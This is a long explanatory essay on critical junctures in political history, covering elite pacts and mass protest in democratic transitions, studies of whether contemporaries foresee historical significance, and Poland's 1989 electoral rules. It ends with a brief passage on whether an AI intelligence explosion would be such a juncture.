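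There is also some evidence of feedback after 1832. *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2025) found that areas that gained representation sent more petitions to Parliament, while areas that lost it sent fewer. It concludes that activism and reform reinforced each other, and that the 1832 act was the critical juncture in British democratisation. But *Ballot or Bullet* (Marcucci, Rohner and Saia, 2022) applies the same label to the 1867 reform, and Parliament extended the vote again in 1884, 1918 and 1928. The more of these reforms count as critical junctures, the more the process resembles gradual change.

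Many technologies have spread without changing political institutions much. Printers worked in East Asia for centuries before Gutenberg without setting off anything like the Reformation. Historians who start with a revolution and look back for an invention will miss such cases. A fairer test would start with a list of major inventions, chosen without regard to their political effects, and count how often lasting institutional change followed.

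## In transitions to democracy, do elite pacts or mass protest shape what follows?

The end of a dictatorship is the standard example of a critical juncture made by identifiable people. The old rules lose their force before new ones exist, and historians can often name the few dozen people who wrote the new ones. Scholars disagree about whose choices matter most. Some emphasise bargains between leaders of the old regime and the opposition, while others emphasise the strikes and demonstrations that push those leaders to bargain at all.

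### The bargain between moderates

In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that elites shape transitions to democracy. In their account, a transition begins with a split inside the regime between hardliners who want to keep it as it is and reformers who think it will eventually need voters' approval. The reformers can then make a pact with moderate opponents in which each side guarantees the other's vital interests. For example, army officers might escape prosecution while opposition parties become legal and compete in free elections.

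Adam Przeworski explained in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) why such a bargain is hard to reach. Reformers can side with the hardliners or the moderate opposition, and the moderates can side with the radicals or the reformers. The numbers rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the reformers' ranking first.

| | Moderates side with radicals | Moderates side with reformers |
|---|---|---|
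| **Reformers side with hardliners** | The old regime survives unchanged (2, 1) | The regime survives with concessions (4, 2) |
| **Reformers side with moderates** | Democracy without guarantees (1, 4) | Democracy with guarantees (3, 3) |

The reformers do better by staying with the hardliners, whatever the moderates do. The moderates expect this and settle for concessions, so the dictatorship continues.

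A pact becomes possible if reformers and moderates both change their rankings. Reformers who think they can win elections may prefer democracy with guarantees to a milder dictatorship. Moderates may also prefer democracy with guarantees if they expect the army to overthrow a democracy without them. Both groups then give it the highest rank, 4, and neither gains by changing sides.

Terry Lynn Karl, who studied Venezuela, concluded in 1990 that no stable Latin American democracy had come from a transition in which mass movements took control from the traditional ruling classes, even briefly. But she warned that elite pacts can lock in a country's inequalities. The negotiators protect what they already have, often at the expense of those left out of the talks.

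### Spain and Venezuela

The two best-known pacts followed dictatorships whose leaders lost power in different ways. In Spain, General Franco died in November 1975 with his regime intact. In Venezuela, a general strike and a military revolt drove out Marcos Pérez Jiménez in January 1958.

| | Spain | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | Moncloa Pacts, October 1977 | Punto Fijo Pact, October 1958 |
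| Who signed | Leaders of the main parties in the new parliament, including the Communists | Leaders of three parties: Democratic Action, the Christian democratic COPEI and the Democratic Republican Union |
| What they agreed | Wage restraint in return for tax reform, social spending and civil liberties | To respect the election result, share cabinet posts and follow a common programme |
| New constitution | 1978 | 1961 |

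Adolfo Suárez, a former Franco official whom the king had made prime minister, persuaded Franco's parliament to vote to abolish itself in November 1976, by 425 votes to 59. He legalised the Communist Party the following April, despite anger in the army, and won the election in June without a majority. With prices rising by about 26 per cent a year, the party leaders agreed in October to limit wage rises to about 22 per cent. A party led by former Franco ministers signed only the economic half of the agreement.

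An amnesty law passed the same month freed political prisoners and protected the dictatorship's officials from prosecution. A committee of seven members of parliament then drafted the constitution. It included members of left-wing, right-wing and Catalan parties, but no Basque nationalists.

Venezuela's leaders wanted to avoid repeating the failure of Democratic Action, which had governed almost alone from 1945 until the army overthrew it in 1948. Its leader, Rómulo Betancourt, concluded that the party had alienated too many powerful groups. In 1958 the three parties excluded the Communists, and related agreements reassured employers, the Church and the officers. Unions accepted restraint in return for recognition and public spending, which oil revenue made affordable. Betancourt won the election and gave ministries to both rival parties.

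The formal coalition lasted only about five years, but the two largest parties kept cooperating and took turns in office. Together they won at least 85 per cent of the vote in every presidential election from 1973 to 1988. Some of the excluded left took up arms in the 1960s and lost.

This arrangement relied on oil money for every group inside it, and in the 1980s the oil price fell. When President Carlos Andrés Pérez let fuel prices and bus fares rise in February 1989, riots broke out, and the security forces killed hundreds of people. Hugo Chávez, an army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 by attacking both parties, and voters approved a new constitution a year later. The fall in the oil price came from outside, but the parties had made its effects worse by controlling so many unions and public appointments that discontented Venezuelans had few ways to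 press for change within the system.

Spain's parties stopped sharing responsibility once the constitution was in place. A coup attempt failed in February 1981, and the next year the Socialists defeated Suárez's former party so badly that it soon dissolved. Spain's pact helped the country through a transition, while Venezuela's kept dividing power and money for decades. That difference may explain why only Venezuela's political system collapsed, though Spain also joined the European Community in 1986 and did not depend on oil.

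By Capoccia and Kelemen's measure, the transitions in Venezuela and Spain were both critical junctures with long legacies. The measure, leverage, divides the length of the legacy by the length of the juncture. Each transition took about three years from the end of the dictatorship to the new constitution. Venezuela's constitution then lasted almost 39 years, a leverage of about 13, and Spain's has lasted 48 years so far, a leverage of about 16.

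### Long protest and lasting democracy

In 1984 the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that mass movements had seldom, if ever, created lasting democracies. The sociologist Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested this claim in *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018). He followed 112 new democracies in 80 countries over about half a century, recorded how long unarmed protest had gone on before each transition, and used survival analysis to estimate how the risk of collapse varied with the length of protest. The longer the protest had lasted, the more likely the democracy was to survive.

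Kadivar argues that a movement cannot last for years without building an organisation, which trains leaders who can later govern, connects them to ordinary citizens and can hold the new government to account. A brief uprising builds much less organisation. Egyptians forced out President Hosni Mubarak after 18 days of protest in 2011, and the army took power again in 2013. In Democracy Paradox's *Mohammed Ali Kadivar on Paths to Durable Democracy* (2022), the interviewer says that recent revolutions succeed before their movements have had time to lay foundations.

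Long protest may also improve the quality of democracy. In *The Long March*, Kadivar, Usmani and Bradlow argue that prolonged unarmed protest before the transition led to progress on all five dimensions of democracy they measured: elections, civil liberties, participation, public deliberation and equality.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan reported in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that 57 per cent of countries were democracies five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, compared with less than 6 per cent after a successful violent one. The method of protest probably does not explain the whole gap, because rebels may take up arms mostly in countries where democracy has poor prospects anyway.

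The book review *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023) objects that Kadivar does not explain why some countries with short periods of protest have had durable democracies while others have not. In Czechoslovakia, for example, the mass protests of 1989 lasted about six weeks, and the Czech Republic is still a democracy.

### How often does pressure from below bring democracy?

In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) checked how many transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 fitted the theory that elites share power because poorer people threaten them. They wrote a short history of every transition in two standard lists. They classed a transition as "distributive conflict" if disadvantaged groups or their representatives mobilised over economic grievances, threatened the rulers, and apparently gave them more to lose than to gain from repression.

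By this generous rule, distributive conflict contributed to 36 of the 65 transitions in one list (55 per cent) and 33 of the 57 in the other (58 per cent). Many of these cases were doubtful. In Niger, for instance, the protesters were mainly civil servants and students, not the poor. Without the doubtful cases, the shares fall to 29 and 35 per cent.

In the remaining transitions, either foreign governments forced the change, as in Panama in 1989, or rival elites fought one another, or the rulers opened up the political system because they expected to stay in control. Turkey's generals, for example, allowed an election in 1983 after crushing the opposition and vetoing most of the new parties, but the one opposition party they had permitted won.

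Haggard and Kaufman also found many distributive conflicts in very unequal countries, where Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that elites will choose repression because they have too much to lose. In the most unequal third of countries, by one measure of income, three quarters of the transitions involved such conflict.

Their data allow a rough comparison of what followed, because they include each new democracy's average score on Polity, a scale from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. In the longer list, the average is 6.3 after distributive conflict and 5.7 after other transitions, a gap small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence against the mobilisation thesis, because the averages exclude the years after a democracy collapses and the categories don't account for how long people protested.

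In *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016) later published their reasons for each classification up to 2008, so other scholars can dispute them case by case. Who protests may matter as much as how many do. Democracy Digest's *What drives democratization* reports research that stresses the role of labour movements, which earlier work on elite-led transitions tended to neglect.

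### Constitutions that dictators leave behind

A pact that promises to protect the old elite may do little for it later. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) recount the political scientist Barbara Geddes's objection that nobody can enforce such promises once the dictator has given up power. Acemoglu and Robinson raise the same problem about elites' promises to protesters.

Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, reply that outgoing rulers can write the promises into a constitution that is hard to change. Of 122 transitions between 1800 and 2006, 80 (66 per cent) began under a constitution from the dictatorship, and only 26 of those 80 countries later replaced it while still democratic. Amending such a constitution may take a two-thirds majority, and a government that ignores part of it weakens its own claim to be obeyed. A clear breach could also give officers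 a signal to act together against the government.

Chile's military regime, for example, left behind unelected senators and an electoral system that favoured the right. Chile abolished the unelected seats in 2005 and the electoral system in 2015, but voters rejected proposed new constitutions in 2022 and 2023.

Albertus and Menaldo then compared democracies under inherited constitutions with other democracies. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes in each year.

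| Outcome | Difference under an inherited constitution |
|---|---|
| Size of government | 1.8 percentage points of GDP smaller |
| Spending on health, education and housing | 0.5 points of GDP lower |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | 0.6 points of GDP lower |
| Adults with the right to vote | 3.6 percentage points fewer |

The gap in social spending is modest but not trivial compared with the average in the data, which was 6 per cent of GDP. Even democracies without an inherited constitution did not clearly spend more on these services than dictatorships did.

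The constitution may partly reflect elite power rather than create it. Elites strong enough to impose one could probably have resisted redistribution without it. The results hold when Albertus and Menaldo control for the type of preceding dictatorship, but that control does not measure how strong the elite was when it left power. Albertus and Menaldo (2013) had earlier found that democracy was associated with more redistribution only where elites had been politically weak during the transition, for instance because they faced revolutionary pressure.

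Their comparison also doesn't test pacts directly. They classify Spain as having an inherited constitution only from 1977 to 1978, and Venezuela only from 1959 to 1961. After that, both count as democracies with their own constitutions, even though party leaders had negotiated the terms. The findings therefore concern rules that rulers imposed before leaving, which are probably more one-sided than rules that both sides bargained over.

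### One transition, two readings

South Africa is a main example both for Kadivar and for Albertus and Menaldo. Kadivar argues that years of unarmed struggle against apartheid built the organisations that made democracy last after 1994. Albertus and Menaldo stress that the outgoing National Party negotiated a share of government for five years, protection for white officials' jobs and a white veto in some local governments. Two decades later, income inequality was higher than at the end of apartheid.

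The two accounts are compatible because they explain different outcomes. Protest may have helped democracy survive while the bargain limited how far it redistributed wealth. In Spain and Venezuela, strikes also preceded each pact. A general strike gives the government more reason to negotiate and the opposition more to offer, if it can call the strike off. Classifying a transition as driven by either protest or pacts can therefore hide how the two worked together.

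### Could strong civil societies explain both?

Countries with many unions, churches and civic associations may be better at sustaining both protest and democracy. Here is an invented example of 100 new democracies in which protest has no effect.

| | Long protest | Short or no protest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong civil society | 32 of 40 survive (80%) | 8 of 10 survive (80%) |
| Weak civil society | 4 of 10 survive (40%) | 16 of 40 survive (40%) |
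| All countries | 36 of 50 survive (72%) | 24 of 50 survive (48%) |

Long protest is associated with a rate of democratic survival 24 percentage points higher only because it is more common where civil society is strong. A researcher can avoid mistaking this for an effect of protest by comparing countries whose civil societies were equally strong before the protests began. Measuring civil society at the time of the transition would be a mistake, because Kadivar thinks protest helps by building organisations, and the comparison would hide that effect.

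Kadivar's sample also contains only countries that became democracies. It leaves out movements that protested for years and lost, so his result does not mean that an opposition should prolong its campaign.

The causes that bring democracy about may differ from those that keep it in place, as Stinchcombe's distinction suggests. Alemán and Yang's *A Duration Analysis of Democratic Transitions and Authoritarian Backslides*, which covers regime changes around the world from 1970 to 1999, found that transitions depended mainly on opposition mobilisation, but that economic and social development was by far the best protection for democracy afterwards. This suggests that protest is not the main reason democracies survive, though it does not refute Kadivar, who measured the length of protest before the transition.

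### Has protest lost its effect?

Some recent studies examine whether the effect of protest depends on its aims and when it happens. Hellmeier and Bernhard (2022), in *Mass Mobilization and Regime Change*, built a measure covering 1900 to 2020 that separates mobilisation for democracy from mobilisation for autocracy. Because crowds can also support a strongman, counting all protests together would hide the difference.

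Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time*, examined campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants between 1900 and 2019. In simplified form, their model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ(t) × M + other factors.

Here p is the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy in a given year. M is 1 during a campaign and for two years after it, and 0 otherwise. The other factors include income, population and the age of the dictatorship. Earlier studies assumed that θ, the effect of mobilisation, was the same in every period, but Dahl and colleagues let it vary with the year t.

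They found no clear effect for most of the twentieth century. The effect became positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and was no longer statistically significant by about 2014. To test whether a few famous cases had produced this pattern, they changed the outcomes of randomly chosen campaigns. More than 20 successes would have to become failures before the peak visibly flattened. About 10 failures after 2010 would have to become successes to remove most of the later decline.

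Dahl and colleagues doubt that any single cause explains the rise and fall, but suggest looking at rulers' incentives and the international environment. The Cold War ended in the middle of the favourable period, and Western governments and donors then pressed dictators harder to hold elections.

Their study concerns whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether the new democracies last, so it does not contradict Kadivar's finding, but it raises doubt about how far that finding extends. Many of the democracies he followed began in the same favourable decades, when foreign support may have helped them survive as well as helping protesters win. Testing this would require enough new democracies from after 2014 to compare, and years to see which survive.

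## How well do people inside a juncture foresee its importance and its results?

Historians recognise a critical juncture partly by its legacy, which the people living through it cannot yet see. The philosopher Arthur Danto made the same argument about historical significance in general in 1965. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse all of it. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last.

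An event's significance also depends on how later generations think. To judge the significance of the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789, a chronicler would have had to predict the French Revolution and how it would change people's ideas about who may rule.

Danto's argument rules out certainty, but people might still guess right most of the time. Many called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic when they happened, and historians still agree. Observers can also see at the time that choices are unusually open, which is half of the definition of a critical juncture, even if they cannot know whether the result will last.

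### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting History* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and the State Department sent each other from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, about one in 1,130, for the official record of American foreign policy.

The diplomats had not rated their cables for historical importance. The researchers therefore built a score from 22 features of how the diplomats had handled each cable, such as how secret it was and whether they had marked it for the president's attention. They flagged every cable above a certain score as historic and measured how well the flags matched the historians' choices. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians chose, and recall is the share of the historians' choices that had a flag. The F1 score combines the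 two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. In a sample with one ordinary cable for each chosen one, the best F1 was 0.86, compared with 0.67 for flagging every cable. The best score fell to 0.33 with 50 ordinary cables for each chosen one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 in the full collection.

This fall can happen even if the diplomats' judgement did not get worse. Suppose a score flags 80 per cent of the important cables and 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 94 per cent of the flagged cables are important. If there are 1,132 ordinary cables for each important one, only 1.4 per cent of the flagged cables are important. Even a fairly good test for rare events will produce many false alarms.

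The researchers then trained a machine learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, and tested it on those from 1979. The historians had chosen 168 of that year's 321,654 cables.

| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' handling | Learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged and later chosen | 17 | 27 |
| Chosen but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
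| Recall | 10% | 16% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The model's F1 was four times as high, but it missed 84 per cent of the historians' choices. Of its 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had flagged correctly. Counting those 83 as correct would raise its F1 to about 0.24.

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was largely right. Their figures also suggest that the diplomats recognised many of the great events of their time, even if they did not foresee which documents historians would want. The cables they had treated as most important were about 40 times as likely to enter the official record as a random cable from 1979, which had a 0.05 per cent chance. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables in the whole collection concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution.

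The cables the model missed are closer to what Danto meant. One was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The department had filed it as an administrative matter, and the model gave it almost the lowest score of any chosen cable. It looks important now because of what later happened to gay rights.

Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) quotes the sociologist Emily Erikson, who points out that the choice of cables rested on the subjective judgement of a few historians. They may also have picked one cable to stand for several similar ones. A larger problem for critical juncture theory is that the historians were choosing documents that help to explain American foreign policy, and a document can do that without having changed anything. The study therefore measures how well diplomats anticipated later historians' interests, which is only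 loosely related to whether the diplomats could tell when an institution was open to change.

### What an observer can check at the time

In April 2020, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger predicted that the COVID-19 pandemic would change the world order forever. The diplomat Richard Haass wrote the same month that it would speed up existing trends more than it would change them.

People had good reasons to think that choices were unusually open. The European Union suspended its limits on government deficits in March 2020. In July its leaders agreed to jointly borrow €750 billion and give more than half of it to member states as grants, an idea that Germany had long resisted. In 2021 the United States began paying most families a monthly allowance for each child.

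Many of these measures did not last. The American allowance ended after six months. A bill to extend it passed the House of Representatives but stalled in an evenly divided Senate. The European deficit limits returned in revised form in 2024. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but without the United States, which was leaving the organisation.

Joint European borrowing is more plausibly a legacy of the pandemic. In 2025 the EU agreed to borrow up to €150 billion more to lend to its members for defence. But it had made loans to members before the pandemic, and the large grants were what was new in 2020. The pandemic therefore looks like a near miss for American family policy and a possible juncture for European public finance. Kissinger's broader claim is hard to assess because "the world order" is not one institution.

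The definition of a critical juncture suggests some signs that observers could look for at the time, but each leaves a question that they cannot answer until they see what happens later.

| Visible at the time | Known only later |
|---|---|
| Officials have suspended the usual rules or procedures | Whether the old rules return |
| People with the power to decide are seriously considering several options | Whether the options would have had different long-term results |
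| Groups that normally block change are weak or divided | Whether those groups recover in time to reverse it |
| A new rule gives people money, jobs or rights that they will want to keep | Whether their support is strong enough to protect it |

The first three signs show that a juncture may be open, and the fourth gives some reason to expect a legacy. The American allowance had all four and still ended, so even the fourth is weak evidence. Anyone relying on these signs would also miss little-noticed decisions such as the clause on court referrals in the Treaty of Rome.

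### Why institutions seldom match their designers' aims

People who know they are at a turning point may still be wrong about where their decisions will lead. In *The Limits of Design* (2000), Pierson criticised the habit of explaining institutions by their effects, as if somebody had intended those effects. Such explanations work if the designers chose the institution for its results, cared about the long run and predicted accurately, but he thinks at least one of these conditions often fails.

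Designers may have motives other than solving a problem. They may choose what seems appropriate over what would work best, as the sociologist Bob Jessop explains in his introduction to the Polish translation, *Ograniczenia planowania*. Designers may also want different things. *The Tailor of Marrakech* (Taagepera and Kaminski 2025) describes how Estonian politicians bargained for two years over the 1992 electoral law. They combined Finnish, Israeli and German features into a system that made people vote for individual candidates but filled most seats from national party lists. Rein Taagepera, an Estonian-born expert who had advised on earlier rules, thinks the result was needlessly complicated.

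Short time horizons discourage politicians from correcting old mistakes and also affect how they design new institutions. In *The Path to European Integration* (1994), Pierson argued that European governments were preoccupied with short-term concerns, which limited their control over how European institutions developed.

Even patient designers can misjudge a complicated institution and be slow to learn of the error. The institution also passes to other people with their own aims. The politicians who drafted Canada's 1867 constitution wanted a strong central government, partly because the United States had just fought a civil war, so they gave it the power to strike down any provincial law. But judges in London, who heard Canada's final appeals until 1949, interpreted the provinces' powers broadly, and federal governments stopped striking down provincial laws in the 1940s. Canada is now one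 of the world's most decentralised federations.

For Pierson, design is more likely to succeed when powerful people have long time horizons, for instance because they expect to deal with one another for many years, or when designers can make commitments that others believe. A poor first design may also improve if people can learn from it and few groups can block reform. The constitutions that dictators leave behind are probably the best evidence for successful design, since the democracies that inherited them tended to have smaller governments, as the people who wrote the constitutions would have wanted.

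People who design reforms may also succeed more often than their public statements suggest. Faguet (2025), in *Complexity in Institutional Reform*, accepts that the effects of reform are unpredictable but argues that politicians often design reforms around private goals they do not announce. A law that promises better local services and fails to provide them may still have weakened a rival, as its sponsor intended. This argument is useful, but if researchers infer the hidden goal from the result, every reform will seem to have succeeded. They need evidence of the goal from before the reform took effect, such as private letters or the minutes of party meetings.

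### Rulers who brought in democracy by mistake

Dictators have a strong interest in knowing what an election or a concession will lead to, so transitions to democracy are a good test of foresight. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, collected 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that qualified as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions. He dropped 46 that matched no identifiable reform, leaving 270. He summarised each episode, using more than 2,000 sources in all, and rated how likely it was that the rulers' mistakes had contributed, on a five-point scale.

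Treisman defines a mistake as choosing an option when another feasible one had a higher expected payoff, judged by the real probabilities rather than the ruler's beliefs. This definition includes sensible decisions based on false information but excludes good gambles that happened to fail.

On average across the eight definitions, mistakes "probably" or "very probably" contributed to 74 per cent of the transitions (range 67 to 85 per cent). Rulers democratised deliberately in 23 per cent, and in the other 3 per cent they lost power without making a clear error. The share with mistakes rose from 59 per cent in the first wave of democratisation, which ended in 1926, to 79 per cent after 1962.

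Alienating the army or the security services was the most common mistake, contributing to 26 per cent of transitions. Mishandled elections and repression that backfired each contributed to 22 per cent. A failed foreign venture contributed to 17 per cent. In 1982, for example, Argentina's military ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands because he thought a British military response was extremely unlikely. Britain retook the islands, Galtieri had to resign, and his successor returned the country to civilian rule.

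A transition to democracy can begin with a ruler's mistake and still involve a bargain later. Treisman counts Spain as democratisation by mistake because Franco had chosen Juan Carlos as his successor and tolerated the rise of Adolfo Suárez, although Juan Carlos and Suárez then reached democracy through deliberate negotiation. Theories in which rulers choose democracy, for instance to prevent a revolution or end a deadlock, fitted 29 per cent of cases on average, including some that began with a mistake.

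To decide that a ruler blundered, Treisman had to judge what would have happened otherwise, and he already knew how each case ended. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, discuss hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had seen it coming. Similarly, a defeat can make a ruler's earlier decision look more foolish than it was. A research assistant independently classified 14 of the cases and found mistakes in 12, as Treisman had, but used the same sources and could have had the same bias.

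Looking for ten kinds of mistake also makes it easy to find at least one. Suppose hindsight led a researcher to wrongly identify each kind in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others. The researcher would find at least one mistake in 65 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰) even if no ruler had made any. But only 26 per cent of cases would show two or more, whereas Treisman found two or more in 50 per cent. Errors at this rate could explain much of his main result but not how often he found multiple mistakes, unless finding one made him more likely to see another.

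As Treisman acknowledges, his sample is also limited to transitions to democracy, so it cannot show how many dictators made the same mistakes and survived. Not every ruler who fell had a better option. Protests and strikes drove Juan de Dios Martínez Mera of Ecuador from office during the Great Depression, and in Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman finds it hard to think of anything that would have saved him.

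Gill and colleagues propose that historians write down what they expect closed archives to contain, and check their predictions when the archives open. They also suggest tournaments in which historians predict what documents they have not seen will contain. One could adapt this to Treisman's question by giving historians the papers from a crisis up to the day of the decision, without naming the country, and asking which option was best for the ruler. If they often chose the same option as the ruler, fewer of these decisions would count as mistakes.

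### The Polish election of 1989

Poland's communists lost power after an election whose rules they had negotiated. After two waves of strikes in 1988, they held talks with the banned trade union Solidarity from February to April 1989. They wanted Solidarity to share responsibility for painful economic reforms and expected to keep control of the government.

The agreement guaranteed the communists and their allied parties 65 per cent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house. Candidates from outside these parties could compete for the remaining seats and for every seat in a new upper house, the Senate. To win, a candidate needed a majority of the votes, if necessary in a second round.

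| Seats | Who could compete | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 299 in the Sejm | The communists and their allies | Communists 173, allies 126 |
| 161 in the Sejm | Independents, in practice mainly Solidarity's candidates | Solidarity 161 |
| 100 in the Senate | Anyone | Solidarity 99 |

The communist party's own seats in the Sejm fell from 245 to 173 (New Eastern Europe, 2019), so it needed its allies for a majority. General Czesław Kiszczak tried to form a government and failed. Two of the allied parties, which had obeyed the communists for decades, then joined Solidarity, and in August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-communist prime minister in the Soviet bloc.

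The political scientist Marek Kaminski, who had run an underground publishing house in the 1980s, showed in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (1999) how much depended on the voting rule. Solidarity won about 70 per cent of the vote and the government side about 25 per cent, but majority voting gave Solidarity every free seat in the Sejm. Under a proportional rule, the government side would have won about a quarter of them:

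299 + 0.25 × 161 ≈ 339 seats, or 74 per cent of the Sejm.

Kaminski's own estimate is 72 to 75 per cent, for the single transferable vote. In this system, voters rank the candidates in a district with several seats, and votes a candidate does not need pass to the voters' next choice. The communists had rejected party lists because they did not want to register opposition parties and hoped that popular television personalities would win seats for them. The single transferable vote would have met both wishes, since people vote for individuals. Kaminski thinks Solidarity would have accepted it too. Estonia's communists agreed to the same system for the 1990 election.

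With 40 extra seats, the government side could have overruled the Senate even after losing almost every seat there. An override needed a two-thirds majority in the Sejm, or 307 votes, and the government side's 299 guaranteed seats left it 8 short, whereas 339 would have been enough. The extra seats would also have made it harder for Solidarity to form a government. Solidarity's 161 seats and the 103 held by the two parties that changed sides made 264, well above the 231 needed for a majority. If Solidarity had won only 121, the total would have been 224.

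The calculation shows that majority voting made a bad defeat much worse, but it does not prove that another rule would have saved communism. If the two allied parties had gained 7 of the 40 extra seats and still changed sides, Solidarity would have had its majority. A quarter of the vote was also a humiliating result for a ruling party, and might have persuaded its allies to leave under any rule.

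### Why the communists chose the wrong rule

Kaminski blames the party's ignorance. Its two leading experts on the electoral law were intelligent amateurs, and when one of its advisers asked a specialist for help, the specialist refused in obscene terms. The party also overestimated its support. About 30 per cent of people refused to answer its polls, many of them probably Solidarity supporters, and some who did answer were afraid to be honest.

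Hayden (2006), in *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, used Politburo records and interviews with most of the main participants, and found instead that the leaders had received good advice and ignored it. The law professor Stanisław Gebethner proposed a proportional system for the Senate, but was told that the party's regional secretaries expected to win under majority voting. Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, wrote to the prime minister on 17 March to recommend proportional voting, which he thought would give the party about 30 of the 100 senators.

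Another adviser, Jerzy Wiatr, suggested giving each voter a single vote in provinces that elected two senators. If Solidarity's 70 per cent had split 50 to 20 between two candidates, a government candidate with 25 per cent would have taken the second seat. If Solidarity had divided its votes evenly, 35 to 35, it would still have won both seats. Wiatr's rule would therefore have helped the party only if Solidarity was badly organised.

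Most of the interviews took place in 1999 and 2000, when everyone knew the result, so people who claim to have foreseen a disaster may be misremembering. Werblan's letter is stronger evidence because he wrote it before the election. It also weakens Kaminski's explanation, at least for the Senate. The leaders had the information but saw little reason to take it seriously. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, told Hayden, "We were used to winning the election no matter what!" In May, polls gave the government parties 14 per cent and Solidarity 40 per cent, but the prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, assumed that the undecided would vote for the government.

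Majority voting would have been a poor choice even if the leaders' estimates had been right. Stanisław Ciosek, one of the negotiators, recalled that the polls had pointed to a roughly equal result. A party with an even chance of winning can expect about half the seats under either majority or proportional voting, but majority voting may give it nearly all of them or none. The government side needed only 8 of the 161 free seats to control two thirds of the Sejm. Under proportional voting, about 5 per cent of the vote would have been enough to win them.

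Solidarity did not foresee the result either. Its leaders had agreed to terms meant to keep them in opposition for four years, and many of their advisers knew as little about electoral systems as the communists did. Kaminski declined an offer to run Solidarity's campaign because he thought he understood too little about campaigning.

### Choosing electoral rules under uncertainty

The Polish communists were not unusual. According to the political scientists Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman, whom Treisman quotes, ruling parties in early twentieth-century Western Europe and post-communist Eastern Europe often "supported electoral rules that later eliminated them from politics". To pick the rule that will give it the most seats, a party has to predict its own vote, the number of rivals and how voters will respond to the new system. A party has little evidence about any of these before a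 country's first free election.

Hungary is the main counterexample. *Institutional choice in new democracies* examines the negotiations over the country's 1989 electoral law and finds that, despite uncertainty, parties generally preferred the rules that would maximise their expected seats, as long as this did not endanger the talks. They tended to adjust their positions when they got better information.

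People can act on their expectations and still be wrong. *Institutional change and persistence* (Benoit and Hayden 2004) models Poland's repeated electoral reforms as the work of parties trying to maximise their seats. *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation* (2002) reports Kaminski's comparison of what Polish parties supported between 1989 and 1993 with what would have served them best. Although the parties were trying to win seats, they backed the rule that turned out to be better for them only about half the time, about as often as they would have by chance.

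The 1993 electoral reform shows how large such errors could be. The 1991 election had produced a very fragmented parliament, and its members adopted a law that favoured larger parties. The right-wing parties that had grown out of Solidarity then ran separately and won about 32 per cent of the vote but only 8 per cent of the seats. The law helped the former communists return to government, although their opponents had passed it.

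Polish politicians did get better at using electoral rules with practice. In 1990 Kaminski attended a two-day seminar on electoral systems and, during the first coffee break, overheard members of one party discussing how to use what they had just learned. One of them, Adam Słomka, set up at least four decoy parties for the 1991 election, which won his party an estimated seven extra seats. Taagepera and Kaminski think the time when politicians might have accepted impartial advice had passed by then. In the summer of 1989 few of them had known enough to ask for it, and once they understood the rules, they used them to compete with one another.

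## Would an intelligence explosion be a critical juncture?

An intelligence explosion would be a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Better systems would do better research and build still better systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI matches human researchers, the world will probably see a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

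Whether AI progress would accelerate in this way depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to its quality S, and reaching quality S takes a total of S^(1/r) units of research. A higher r means quality rises faster with research. The time to double the quality is then proportional to S^(1/r)/S, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

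| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Under 3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the evidence from various kinds of software points to an r above 1, but they give this loop only about an even chance of making progress accelerate. The loop would also have to level off eventually. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles that the calculation leaves out. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The paper concludes that better algorithms might overcome both, because they have made experiments and training more efficient in the past.

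### AI research in late 2026

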